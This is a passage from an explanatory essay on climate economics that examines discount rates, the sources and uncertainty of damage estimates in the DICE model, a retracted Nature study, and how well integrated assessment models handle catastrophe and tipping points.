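The half is the climate beta, which measures how far investments in climate protection share the risks of the whole economy. A beta of 1 means that they share those risks fully, and a beta of 0 means that their returns are unrelated to how the economy does. DICE gives a reason to expect a positive beta, because it treats damage as a share of output. Preventing a given amount of warming then saves the most dollars in futures where people are already rich and need them least, so it is worth less than a safe asset with the same average payoff. But if warming were the main thing that could make the world poor, cutting emissions would bring the largest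 benefits when people needed them most. The beta would then be negative, and the right rate would be below 2%. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that they have little evidence for their figure.

Of the 4.5%, 2.5 points are a risk premium, which leaves 2 for growth and the pure rate together. If consumption per person grows by nearly 2% a year and φ is about 1, growth accounts for almost all of those 2 points, and the pure rate must be close to zero, as Stern wanted. Most of the difference between 1.4% and 4.5% is therefore a disagreement about risk. That is at least a question evidence could help answer, although there is little of it so far.

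Uncertainty about the future also lowers the discount rate for distant harm. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but argued that economists are much less sure of the right rate than they usually admit. If 1% and 5% are equally likely to be correct, a $1,000 loss in a century is worth either $370 or $7.60 today. The average is $189, which is equivalent to using a single rate of 1.7%. For a loss ten years away, the same method gives 2.8%. The high rate makes distant losses so small that the average depends almost entirely on the low rate. Newell, Pizer and Prest, in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, draw on a large literature that reaches this result.

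In DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus treat the average growth rate as uncertain, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If growth is low, future people will be poorer and each dollar of damage will hurt them more, so those futures get extra weight. With φ at 1, this lowers the average discount rate over a century by about half a percentage point.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

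In 2014, Drupp and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They identified 627 and analysed replies from 197, 185 of which gave numbers. The median recommended rate was 2% and the mean was 2.27%, and answers ranged from 0 to 10%. More than three quarters would accept 2%, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's position had more support than Nordhaus's, with 30% of the economists recommending 1.4% or less and 9% recommending 4.5% or more.

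That comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus. The survey asked for a discount rate for benefits already adjusted for risk, so the comparable figure in DICE-2023 is the riskless rate of 2%, which equals the survey's median.

Even within the agreed range, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% lowers the price in DICE-2023 from $485 to $87. The economists disagreed most about the pure rate, for which the most common answer was zero, the mean 1.1% and the highest 8%. Few seem to have used the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues applied it to each person's own values for growth, φ and the pure rate, the result matched that person's recommended rate in only 36 cases. On average, the rule gave a rate 1.2 percentage points higher. Many respondents said they had allowed for uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature, which the simple rule leaves out.

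The choice of experts also matters. Eleven members of a panel that had advised the Environmental Protection Agency answered the survey, and their median rate was 3%, which would halve the price compared with 2%. Economists working in Europe recommended 1.9% on average, and those elsewhere 2.6%. Growth forecasts and moral views might both depend on where the experts live, though estimates of a physical quantity normally would not.

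Part of the question is moral, so the same researchers later put it to philosophers. For *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues found 46 philosophers who had published on discounting. 29 replied, but only 15 gave any numbers. Their mean rate was 2.27%, the same as the economists', and all but one would accept 2%. With so few answers, the survey could have missed a fairly large difference between the professions.

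The philosophers reached their rate differently. Their median pure rate was zero and their median φ was 1.3, compared with 0.5% and 1 for the economists. Nesje and colleagues ran an updated version of DICE with each group's median views, taken from respondents who had given both numbers. In both cases, the best policy held warming to about 1.4 °C in 2100, and the SCC for 2020 was slightly over $200.

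The agreement between the economists and the philosophers depends on a growth forecast. Those runs used a pure rate of time preference of 0.5% and an elasticity of marginal utility of 1 for the economists, and 0.075% and 1.25 for the philosophers. Under the Ramsey rule, both pairs give a discount rate of 2.2% if consumption grows by 1.7% a year, which is the economists' average forecast. If growth stopped, the rates would be 0.5% and 0.075%, and $1,000 of harm a century from now would count as $607 today at the economists' rate and $928 at the philosophers'.

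The study appeared in 2023 as *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, and a discount rate cannot capture some of those reasons. One philosopher would set both the pure rate and φ to zero when one generation wrongfully harms another, which makes the discount rate zero at any growth rate, and gave climate change as an example. The welfare equation in DICE cannot represent this view because it does not distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them.

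Several respondents doubted that they were the right people to ask. One economist wrote that economists have "very little special expertise in knowing the 'right' number", and one philosopher thought that nobody was qualified to make such value judgements and that the rate should come from political deliberation. Drupp and colleagues reply that specialists have at least spent far more time on the problem than anyone else. That gives them an advantage in reasoning about it. They can separate the chance that humanity dies out, which justifies some discounting, from the claim that later people matter less. They can also recognise that a high φ reduces the weight given to future benefits when the economy is growing. This matters beyond climate because the same exponent has a similar role in some economic models of AI. But specialists can't determine whether a pure rate of 1% is right just by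 working out its consequences.

Governments have had to pick a discount rate anyway. According to Pindyck, the Obama administration's working group chose 3% for its central estimate because all its members could accept it, and never claimed it was correct. When New York state later used 2% instead of 3%, its price for a ton of carbon dioxide rose from $40 to $125.

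## Where do the damage estimates come from?

In DICE-2023, 3 °C of warming reduces output by 3.1%, and this loss is the sum of three parts. A synthesis of published studies gives 1.62%, a study of climate tipping points adds 1%, and Barrage and Nordhaus added 0.5% by their own judgement. All three parts grow in the same proportion as warming increases, so about half of the damage at any level of warming comes from the synthesis, a third from tipping points and a sixth from judgement.

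They justify the 0.5% by noting that the studies in the synthesis generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, and that some recent research came too late to include. These are good reasons to add something, but they don't imply 0.5% any more than 0.2% or 3%.

### The synthesis behind the 1.6%

The synthesis builds on Nordhaus and Moffat's (2017) review, *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*. They wanted to avoid picking studies by hand, so they began with a formal search of an economics database. The search returned nearly 1,700 papers, only 11 of which contained enough information to work out a global loss, and it missed many studies they already knew about. They filled the gaps from their own knowledge and from an earlier survey by Richard Tol, the economist behind the FUND model. They checked the 21 estimates in the 2014 version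 of Tol's survey and found that 10 were wrong or impossible to reproduce.

This left 36 usable estimates from 27 studies. Nordhaus and Moffat gave each a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how independent and informative they thought it was, and nearly half got 0.1 or less. About ten of the estimates on their list were Nordhaus's own, alone or with a co-author, so without some adjustment old versions of DICE would have helped to set the damages in new ones. In practice the weights made little difference. The preferred result was a loss of 1.63% at 3 °C, with a forecast error of 1.77 points either way, which does not exclude a small gain. (Barrage and Nordhaus describe their 1.62% as an increase from 1.22%, although the review's preferred figure was already 1.63%.)

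Nordhaus and Moffat chose not to call their review a meta-analysis. In medicine, a meta-analysis pools separate trials of the same drug on similar patients, and each trial adds independent information. Studies of climate damage share data and authors, and often build on one another, so pooling them reduces the error by much less than pooling the same number of independent studies would.

### Adding up losses by sector

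The oldest method estimates damage one industry at a time. Nordhaus (1991), in *To Slow or Not to Slow*, sorted the sectors of the 1981 American economy by their exposure to the weather. The most exposed sectors, farming, forestry and fishing, made up about 3% of national income, and moderately exposed sectors such as construction and energy made up another 10%. He judged that warming would have a negligible effect on the remaining 87%, which included manufacturing, mining, finance, trade and government.

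For 3 °C of warming, he estimated that the United States would lose $6.2 billion a year, or 0.26% of national income, with $5.3 billion of that due to rising seas. Estimates for farming ran from a loss of $10.6 billion to a gain of $9.7 billion. His total implies that he took the midpoint, so farming added little to it. He then raised the loss to about 1% of national income to allow for everything he had not measured, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc". His hunch was that the true figure was unlikely to exceed 2%. He applied the American result to the whole world, but warned that small, poor countries might suffer far more.

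The Conversation's *Nobel prize-winning economics of climate change is misleading and dangerous* criticises the 87% assumption and the IPCC for repeating it two decades later. Nordhaus had a point that skills, technology and access to markets matter much more to most businesses than climate does. But heat can also reduce productivity indoors. Legal Planet's *Climate Impacts* (2014) quotes a study of call centres in which each extra degree between 22 °C and 29 °C cut productivity by 1.8%, and another in which a week of outside temperatures above 90 °F (32 °C) reduced output at American car factories by 8%. If 3 °C of warming cut productivity at the call-centre rate in just a tenth of the industries that Nordhaus set aside, the loss would be about 0.5% of national income, nearly twice his measured total. Air conditioning would prevent some of that loss, at a cost.

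Adding up damages by sector lets a reader see where every dollar comes from. But it counts as zero any missing sector and any harm that spreads from one sector to another.

### Comparing warm places with cool ones

In a second approach, economists compare income or land values in warmer and cooler places and use the difference as a guide to what warming would do, without listing each way warming causes damage. People in hot places have had generations to adapt, so the comparison includes adaptation, which is very hard to estimate separately.

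But warm and cool places differ in many other ways. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) gives the example of American farming, which depends on topsoil that formed in past climates and on a single political system that distributes the harvest, neither of which would move north with the temperature. The paper concludes that regional differences are in principle irrelevant to global warming over time. That seems too strong, since crops and human bodies have much the same limits everywhere. Still, the comparison works best for a small change that leaves trade and institutions as they are, and it cannot detect the effects of anything that hardly varies between places, such as sea level.

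The results also depend heavily on what researchers compare. One study on Nordhaus and Moffat's list relates economic activity to climate and finds a tiny gain at 2.2 °C. Another relates self-reported happiness to climate and implies a loss equivalent to 17.8% of income at 4 °C. Nordhaus and Moffat gave the happiness studies a low weight because they thought them uninformative about the long run.

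### Relating yearly weather to growth

More recent studies compare each country with itself. If Kenya's economy tends to grow more slowly in hot years than in cool ones, Kenya's history and institutions can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both. However, this comparison measures the effects of weather, not climate. A farmer can't change crops because of one hot summer but may do so after twenty, so the estimates may overstate the damage from lasting warming. They may also understate it, because a farmer can pump groundwater through one drought but not through twenty.

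The studies must also assume how long the harm lasts. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) explains that a hot year might lower the level of output for a while, or it might lower growth and leave the country permanently poorer. The two look similar over a few years but very different over a century. If a degree of warming lowers output by 1%, a country that stays a degree warmer for 75 years ends up 1% poorer than it would otherwise have been, but if the warming takes one percentage point off growth every year, the country ends up 53% poorer.

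Equations in which temperature affects economic growth can also produce implausibly large gains. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) reports that, without a cap, cold countries become so rich by the 22nd century that their gains outweigh the losses of hot countries, which cannot exceed 100% of output. The paper limits the gains to 500% of a country's output, a figure that cannot be estimated from weather records. Tol (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, rejects equations in which the level of temperature affects growth as inconsistent with the climate literature, but accepts in principle equations in which a change in temperature affects growth.

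Finally, *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) finds that no climate variable explains much of the variation in economic growth. Wars, debt crises and commodity prices matter far more from year to year, so a few unusual observations can greatly change the damage estimate.

### The retracted Nature study

This happened to one of the most prominent studies of recent years, *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in Nature in April 2024. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz used data on regions within countries, included daily extremes as well as averages, and estimated how long the effect on growth lasts. According to Retraction Watch (2025), they projected losses of $38 trillion a year by 2049 and world output 62% lower by 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* recounts that the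 Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, based an update of its climate scenarios on the paper.

In August 2025 Nature published two critiques. The first traced much of the excess over earlier estimates to data from Uzbekistan. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The data came from a different source starting in 2000, which made output appear to jump. When the critics removed Uzbekistan, the estimate was consistent with the earlier literature.

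The second critique, Christof Schötz's *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (2025), concerned the margin of error. Regions of the same country tend to boom and slump together, so a hundred regions in one recession do not provide a hundred independent observations. Schötz argued that the results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction for this correlation.

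Kotz and colleagues accepted most of this and revised the analysis. Their central estimate of the income loss by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, while the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They added new statistical controls at the same time as they corrected the data, so the small change in the central estimate is less reassuring than it looks. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still left out correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. Kotz and colleagues replied that correlations fade with distance.

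The paper has been retracted in a notice dated 3 December 2025, which Retraction Watch quotes as describing the changes as "too substantial for a correction". Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts responsibility for the error and says the team will submit a new version. The revised manuscript had been public since August 2025 but had not yet passed peer review.

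### Three times the damage

The tripled damages that raise the SCC for 2020 on the best path from $50 to $124 come from a 2017 analysis by the economists Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner. Barrage and Nordhaus regard a loss of 9% at 3 °C as a reasonable middle ground among the preferred results of that analysis. Nordhaus had already compared the two damage functions in his Nobel paper to show how uncertain damages are. *Between Two Worlds* (2022) points out that both functions came from the same technique, a statistical summary of existing studies.

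Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, have since expanded their data from 26 estimates to 105. Their preferred equation gives the loss D as a percentage of output:

D = 0.622 × T^1.5 + 1.775 × T^1.5 (for catastrophes) + 1.997 × T (for effects on growth)

At 3 °C the first term is 3.2%, the second 9.2% and the third 6.0%. The total is 3.2% without catastrophes or growth effects, and 18.5% with both. Howard and Sterner's best estimate is between 7.1% and 12.6%. To get it, they multiply the growth term by 60%, a published estimate of the probability that growth effects belong in the calculation, and treat catastrophes in two alternative ways.

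Howard and Sterner attribute the gap between their estimate and DICE's mainly to the choice and weighting of studies, and to their controls for method. The controls matter because some studies cover only market losses while others include catastrophes, so a simple average would depend on how many of each kind exist.

The three terms are not equally well supported, though. The standard error of the catastrophe term is larger than the term itself. The growth term depended heavily on the paper by Kotz and colleagues. When Howard and Sterner replaced that paper with the critics' corrected version, the term fell by about half and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. These results do not show that either effect is zero. But the data best support the 3.2% in their function, which is twice the 1.6% in DICE and much closer to it than the headline figures are.

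### A larger estimate from global temperature

Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig think that nearly all the studies of yearly weather have used the wrong temperature measure. These studies usually subtract whatever happens to all countries in the same year, to remove the effects of events like a global recession, but this also removes any harm that a warmer planet causes everywhere at once. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) therefore relates output to the average temperature of the whole globe, including the oceans.

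They track world output over the decade after global temperature departs from its trend. In data for 173 countries since 1960, a departure equivalent to 1 °C of warming lowers output per person by 14% after six years, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 22%. A longer series for 43 countries, starting in 1860, gives an estimate of 18%. Because the extra warmth partly fades, they scale these results up and conclude that a permanent 1 °C rise lowers world output by more than 20%. The resulting SCC is above $1,200, with an interval from $399 to $2,015.

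They project that if the world reaches 3 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, about two degrees more than in 2024, output will be 53% lower than it would be without the further warming. In DICE-2023, warming from 1 °C to 3 °C lowers output by 2.8%.

The mechanism is plausible. Global temperature predicts droughts, extreme heat, wind and rain better than a country's own temperature does, and Bilal and Känzig find that these extremes account for about half of the effect. However, global temperature gives only one observation per year, so anything else that affected the world economy in a warm year could distort the result. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* leaves their study out for this reason. Bilal and Känzig address the problem by controlling for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and their estimate also holds when they exclude El Niño years and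 volcanic eruptions.

A harder problem is that the temperature departures in the record are far smaller than 1 °C, and people may respond differently to a lasting change that they expect. The result also implies that output per person would be over 20% higher today if the world had not warmed since 1960. Bilal and Känzig answer that small yearly losses are easy to miss among the economy's ordinary ups and downs. That is true, but it also makes the claim hard to check.

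The estimate has changed a good deal between versions of the paper. In November 2024, Bilal and Känzig put the loss at 12% per degree and the SCC at $1,367. The figures above come from the January 2026 revision, and the Quarterly Journal of Economics published the paper that year.

### Evidence, extrapolation and opinion

The best-supported claim in the DICE damage function is that 2 or 3 °C of warming would reduce output by a few per cent, counting only the effects economists have measured. The evidence for even this claim is indirect, because nobody has observed an economy in a world that warm.

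The shape of the curve is less certain. When Nordhaus and Moffat estimated the exponent from the data, it averaged about 1.3. Howard and Sterner use 1.5, and DICE uses 2. The exponent affects the SCC because it changes the curve's slope. If the loss at 3 °C is 3.1% of output, damages at that point rise by about 1.4% of output per degree with an exponent of 1.3, compared with 2.1% with an exponent of 2. Nordhaus and Moffat still consider the square a reasonable approximation, and they found no sign of a sudden jump in damages. But most of their estimates lie between 2 and 4 °C, so they provide little evidence about damages at higher temperatures.

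Beyond 4 °C, the damage function is extrapolated. Barrage and Nordhaus argue that the limited range is acceptable because their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. Later years carry little weight at a discount rate of 4.5%, but lowering the rate on ethical grounds gives them more weight and makes the results depend more on the part of the curve with the least evidence.

Opinion plays an open part in the 0.5% figure and a less visible part in the choice of which studies to trust. The 1% for tipping points falls in between, because it comes from a published model of events that have not happened yet.

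Newer work has narrowed the range of estimates for only one method, which uses each country's own temperature. These studies now mostly imply a loss of 1 to 3% for a permanent degree of warming. Bilal and Känzig get about 3% when they use local temperature, with a social cost of carbon of $149. The large remaining disagreement is over whether a warmer planet does harm that cancels out when countries are compared. Across methods, the range is wider and higher than it was in 1991. Nordhaus's hunch then was that the loss would not exceed 2% of output, and his model now estimates 3.1%.

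## Can the models handle catastrophe?

In 2008 Nordhaus warned that DICE and similar models are of little help in studying possible catastrophes. Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010) quote this warning in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty* and ask what it would take to make DICE forecast a catastrophe. This is hard to do, partly because of how DICE represents economic growth.

### Why DICE recovers from almost anything

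In the DICE output equation, A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, warming can reduce capital (K) by leaving people with less to invest, but it cannot change productivity (A) or population (L).

Suppose warming destroys half of output every year, forever, and people keep saving the same share of what is left. Investment falls, so the capital stock shrinks and output falls further. But because the exponent on capital is only 0.3, each round of decline is smaller than the last. Capital and net output both settle at 0.5^(1/0.7), or about 37%, of the level they would otherwise have reached. After that, the economy grows as fast as it would have without warming. If income per person then grows 2% a year, it returns to its original level in about 50 years. Recovery takes about 165 years if the yearly loss is 90%, and about 280 if it is 98%.

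In *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, the economist Steve Keen and five co-authors ran this kind of test on an earlier version of DICE. In one run they made the damage coefficient 77 times as large, so that 2.3 °C of warming destroyed 98% of output. The planner stopped all emissions immediately, consumption fell below $400 a year per person, and growth eventually resumed. In a slightly milder run, output caught up with Nordhaus's standard projection by 2500. The program failed to find a solution only when damage reached about 99%.

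Some of the intermediate numbers make no economic sense. At the worst point, each dollar of capital supports $20 of yearly output, compared with about 30 cents in the United States in 2019. Population also stays on its projected path, so nobody in the model starves even if $400 is too little to live on.

Keen and colleagues conclude that DICE cannot generate an economic collapse. That is right if a collapse has to be permanent, but most people would also use the word for a 98% loss that lasts for generations, and the planner does treat such a loss as an emergency. DICE has no way for a disaster to make itself worse, for example through famine, war or the loss of technical knowledge.

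Economists had already tried to fix part of this. In 2015, Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern let warming damage capital and productivity as well as current output, and used a steeper damage function. In some of their runs, the best policy ended emissions about a century earlier than in standard DICE. Keen and colleagues accept that such changes lead to much stronger policy, but they expect consumption to eventually recover in this version too.

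They also accuse Nordhaus of misreading the science on tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Nordhaus had defended a smooth damage function by citing a 2008 survey led by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, who is one of Keen's co-authors. He read it as finding no critical tipping point with a time horizon of less than 300 years until warming reached 3 °C. Lenton's team actually put the threshold for Arctic summer sea ice at 0.5 to 2 °C and the one for the Greenland ice sheet at 1 to 2 °C, and warned that the world could cross both this century. The 300 years was how long Greenland's ice would take to melt after that. Keen and colleagues are right about the text, but the slow melting still matters for the price of carbon, because a loss three centuries away has almost no present value when discounted at 4.5% a year.

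Earlier versions of DICE included catastrophe only as an average. In the 2007 version, Nordhaus multiplied the size of a possible disaster by its probability and added the result, 1.2% of output at 2.5 °C and 4.7% at 6 °C, to ordinary damages. The model's planner therefore faces a certain cost rather than a chance of disaster.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the average damage from climate change may not be finite. His "dismal theorem" combines a point about evidence with a point about welfare.

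Scientists have to estimate from limited data how widely the possible values of quantities such as climate sensitivity are spread. If they knew the spread, they might use a normal distribution, in which the probability of extreme values quickly falls to almost zero. Allowing for uncertainty about the spread turns this into a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability falls slowly as values become more extreme. Ackerman and colleagues explain informally that nobody can learn much about the worst 1% of cases from 100 or fewer valid observations.

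The point about welfare comes from the exponent φ in the welfare equation, which also determines how much welfare falls when people become very poor. With φ at 2, as in the 2007 version of DICE, the welfare from consuming c is −1/c. Welfare becomes twice as negative each time consumption halves, so it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

A simple example shows what happens when the two combine. Suppose a catastrophe could halve consumption any number of times, the chance of n halvings is proportional to 1/n³ (a fat tail), and each further halving roughly doubles the harm. Up to four halvings, the chance falls faster than the harm grows, so each step adds less to the expected loss than the one before. After that, the harm grows faster than the chance falls. Five halvings are 51% as likely as four but about twice as harmful, so they add slightly more to the expected loss. Ten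 halvings add about four times as much as four, twenty add more than 500 times as much, and the total grows without limit. With a normal distribution, the chance would eventually fall much faster than the harm grows, and the total would be finite.

If the expected loss is infinite, cost-benefit analysis can't set a carbon price, because almost any sacrifice that reduces the risk seems worthwhile. Weitzman himself drew a more moderate conclusion, that fat-tailed uncertainty can easily matter more than the discount rate. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011).

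The theorem holds only if losses can approach everything people have, the probability of larger losses falls slowly enough, and people are strongly averse to risk. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but found that these conditions exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. For instance, if φ is below 1, even a fall to zero consumption causes only a finite loss of welfare. DICE-2023 sets φ at about 1, close to that threshold.

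Capping the loss also makes the expected loss finite. If the cap in the example is five halvings, which would leave people with about 3% of their present consumption, moving it to ten makes the expected loss nearly four times as large, and moving it to twenty multiplies it by another 160. Twenty halvings would leave each person with a millionth of what they have now, which no one could survive, so Nordhaus has good reason to reject the infinite result. A realistic cap lies near the point where people can no longer stay alive. Setting it means deciding how bad human extinction would be, which cannot be determined from climate data. The same problem arises in growth models of AI risk.

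Ackerman and colleagues looked for Weitzman's effect in DICE. They drew climate sensitivity from a distribution with a median of about 3 °C and a 1% chance of exceeding 10 °C, and drew the exponent in the damage function from a range of 1 to 5. The average result hardly changed between 1,000 and 500,000 draws, whereas if the expected loss were infinite, it should have kept getting worse as they added draws and hit rarer extremes. One reason is that DICE-2007's damage function reduces consumption only in proportion to a power of the temperature, however hot the world gets, while the chances of extreme temperatures in their distribution fall faster than any power.

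The average was stable, but some cases were very bad. Consumption never dropped below its starting level with an exponent of 2 or 3, even with a climate sensitivity of 10 °C, but it did with an exponent of 4 or 5. In those cases, the best policy eliminated emissions within 30 years, compared with 200 years in standard DICE. The outcome depends heavily on the exponent, and Ackerman and colleagues call their own probabilities for it "arbitrary" and "fact-free".

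### Choosing between damage curves

Weitzman proposed a steeper damage function in 2012. As Cai (2025) explains in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, he added a term with a high exponent to the quadratic in DICE, so that half of output would be lost at 6 °C:

loss = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + (T ÷ 20.46)² + (T ÷ 6.081)^6.754)

Without the last term, this is close to the function Nordhaus was using at the time. The table compares the two, along with DICE-2023.

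| Share of output lost at | 1 °C | 3 °C | 6 °C | 12 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic term only | 0.24% | 2.1% | 7.9% | 26% |
| With Weitzman's extra term | 0.24% | 2.9% | 50% | 99% |
| DICE-2023 | 0.35% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 50% |

At 1 °C the extra term adds about 0.0005% of output, or less than $1 billion a year in a world economy of $135 trillion, which is too little to detect. Even at 3 °C the gap between the first two curves is smaller than the disagreement among damage studies. But at 6 °C one curve implies a loss that a few years of growth would make up, while the other implies a catastrophe. Pindyck concludes that putting 5 or 7 °C into the DICE damage function is "a meaningless exercise".

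The low damage estimates at high temperatures look implausible. Keen and colleagues cite research projecting that New York would have 55 days a year of potentially deadly heat and humidity if the world warmed by 5.5 °C. DICE-2023 estimates a loss of 10.5% of output at that temperature. This physical evidence is a reason to prefer a steeper damage curve, but we can't determine from it whether the right figure is 30% or 80%.

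Economic data can rule out some damage functions. In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) took growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund, which leave out climate effects, and checked whether subtracting estimated climate damage brought them closer to what happened. At best, the subtraction reduced the forecast error by about 6%. The most severe damage functions predicted contractions in some countries that were inconsistent with their actual growth. This is evidence against functions that imply heavy losses already, but not against one like Weitzman's, which is almost flat up to the present temperature and steep at higher temperatures.

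Climate scientists tend to favour the steep curves. In February 2026 the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, which draws on the judgement of 68 climate scientists. They largely agreed that current damage functions understate the risk, because global averages hide local extremes and failures can spread from one sector to another. Farming is only about 4% of world output, for example, but if it collapsed, the rest of the economy could hardly carry on as before. *Recalibrating Climate Risk* also criticises the assumption that growth continues indefinitely at a somewhat lower rate, which is what lets DICE recover.

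It then combines several possible curves into an "expert-calibrated" damage function. According to *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of the study written by Altiorem, a sustainable-finance library, this function gives losses of 44% to 88% of output at 3 °C, compared with 3.1% in DICE-2023. Some of the increase comes directly from the decision to include thresholds for collapse in the new function. The choice of experts also matters, because a climate scientist knows much more than an economist about what a 3 °C world would be like physically, but not necessarily about how far farmers, firms and governments would adapt to it. The study puts little weight on any single number. It recommends that regulators report wide ranges and make the financial system resilient to severe outcomes, without trying to price the risk precisely.

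### Adding tipping points

Another approach is to model particular disasters. Cai reviews a group of stochastic models, in which chance events occur as the simulation runs. One of them, DSICE, adds random tipping and random economic growth to DICE-2007. The chance of tipping in a given period is:

p = 1 − e^(−λ × (T − T₀))

The chance of passing a tipping point is zero below the threshold temperature T₀ and rises with further warming at a rate set by λ (lambda). Once a tipping point is passed, the damage builds up in stages, and both the length of the stages and the final loss are uncertain.

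The planner in DSICE knows these odds but not when the tipping will happen, and is willing to pay to delay it. The social cost of carbon is therefore well above its level in DICE until the tipping occurs. It then drops immediately, although most of the damage is still to come, because emitting another ton can no longer help cause an event that has already started. But if passing one tipping point makes others more likely, the social cost of carbon can jump instead.

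Cai, Lenton and Thomas Lontzek applied this framework in 2016 to five tipping points that affect one another: a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a more persistent El Niño. Including all five raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold.

Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner found a much smaller effect in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021). The paper is the source of the 1% that Barrage and Nordhaus add to damages at 3 °C. It combined published models of eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost and the release of methane from the ocean floor, into one model with damages for 180 countries. In the main estimate, the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with roughly a 10% chance of more than doubling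 it. Dietz and his colleagues thought most of their numbers were probably too low, because the literature they used left out some tipping points and many of the interactions. Keen, Lenton and others objected in a published letter that damages this small could not be reconciled with the science.

Interactions explain only part of the gap between 25% and nearly eightfold. The 2016 model also assumes stronger risk aversion and takes the likelihood of tipping from a survey of scientists. Both studies carefully calculate what follows from their inputs, but no one has measured the effect of an ice sheet's collapse on world output.

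Weitzman's problem also applies to stochastic models. The random shocks to growth in DSICE start out as unbounded normal distributions. Its builders replace them with bounded ones, and Cai explains that this keeps the expected values finite. This amounts to choosing a cap, which is a sensible step that any modeller would need to take.

### Pindyck's three numbers

Pindyck thinks that the possibility of catastrophe should drive climate policy and that IAMs are the wrong tool for studying it. He would skip modeling the chain from emissions to warming to damage and ask experts directly how likely a very large loss is, whether it comes from extreme warming or from moderate warming with extreme effects.

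As an illustration, he supposes that in 50 years, without new climate policy, there is a 20% chance of losing 10% of output, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%. That leaves a 65% chance of no catastrophe. The expected loss is:

0.20 × 10% + 0.10 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 2% + 3% + 2.5% = 7.5%

A third of the total comes from the least likely case. To turn this into a carbon price, Pindyck divides the present value of avoiding the loss by the tons of carbon dioxide emissions that would have to be cut. Suppose output would otherwise be $200 trillion a year, the loss starts in 50 years and lasts forever, and preventing it means cutting 1 trillion tons. The price is then $912 a ton at a discount rate of 1%, $114 at 3%, and $26 at 5%.

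So the discount rate matters as much here as in DICE, as Pindyck acknowledges. The result is also an average over all the tons avoided, which could differ a lot from the social cost of carbon if most of the danger lies beyond a threshold. In its favour, the calculation fits on a few lines, and anyone who disagrees with it can see which number to dispute.

Pindyck offers his three probabilities only as an example. In practice he would want figures "acceptable to a range of economists and climate scientists", and he expects agreement on them to be easier than agreement on the details of an IAM, which seems optimistic. In the early 1990s Nordhaus asked 19 specialists, himself included, how much output the world would lose if it warmed by 6 °C by 2090. Keen and colleagues report that the best guesses of those who answered ranged from 0.8% to 62%. The eight economists from outside environmental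 economics rated the potential for calamity about a thirtieth as high as the natural scientists did. Researchers have since done larger surveys of the kind Pindyck suggests, but agreement among experts would not by itself show that they had good grounds for their answers.

Pindyck dismisses Monte Carlo simulation, in which modellers run an IAM many times with randomly drawn inputs, because the probability distributions are arbitrary. The same objection applies to his proposal. If the chance of losing half of output is 2% instead of 5%, the expected loss falls to 6%, and if it is 10%, the expected loss rises to 10%. Nobody has data that could show which probability is right. An expert who answers "5%" must have some view about emissions, warming and how societies cope, and that view is harder to inspect in a single number than in a set of equations.

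The result also depends on which outcomes are included. With φ at 2, Pindyck's gamble is as bad as a certain loss of about 10%, somewhat more than its average loss. Adding a 1% chance of losing 99% of output would make it as bad as a certain loss of 52%. With a 0.1% chance instead, the equivalent certain loss would be 18%.

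## Do the models only return their makers' assumptions?

Pindyck's proposal to replace IAMs with a few probabilities is part of a broader attack on the models. In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) says they tell us "very little". He makes four claims that need separate answers: modellers choose key inputs arbitrarily; this freedom lets them reach almost any result; running a model many times with random inputs cannot make up for not knowing the right equations; and using a computer makes one person's opinion look like science.

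Every model returns its makers' assumptions to some extent. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will carry a train relies entirely on assumptions about the steel, the load and the shape of the bridge. People accept this because laboratory tests leave the engineer little choice about the strength of steel. The serious objection to DICE is that the evidence leaves its builders a lot of choice, including about inputs that strongly affect the price of carbon.

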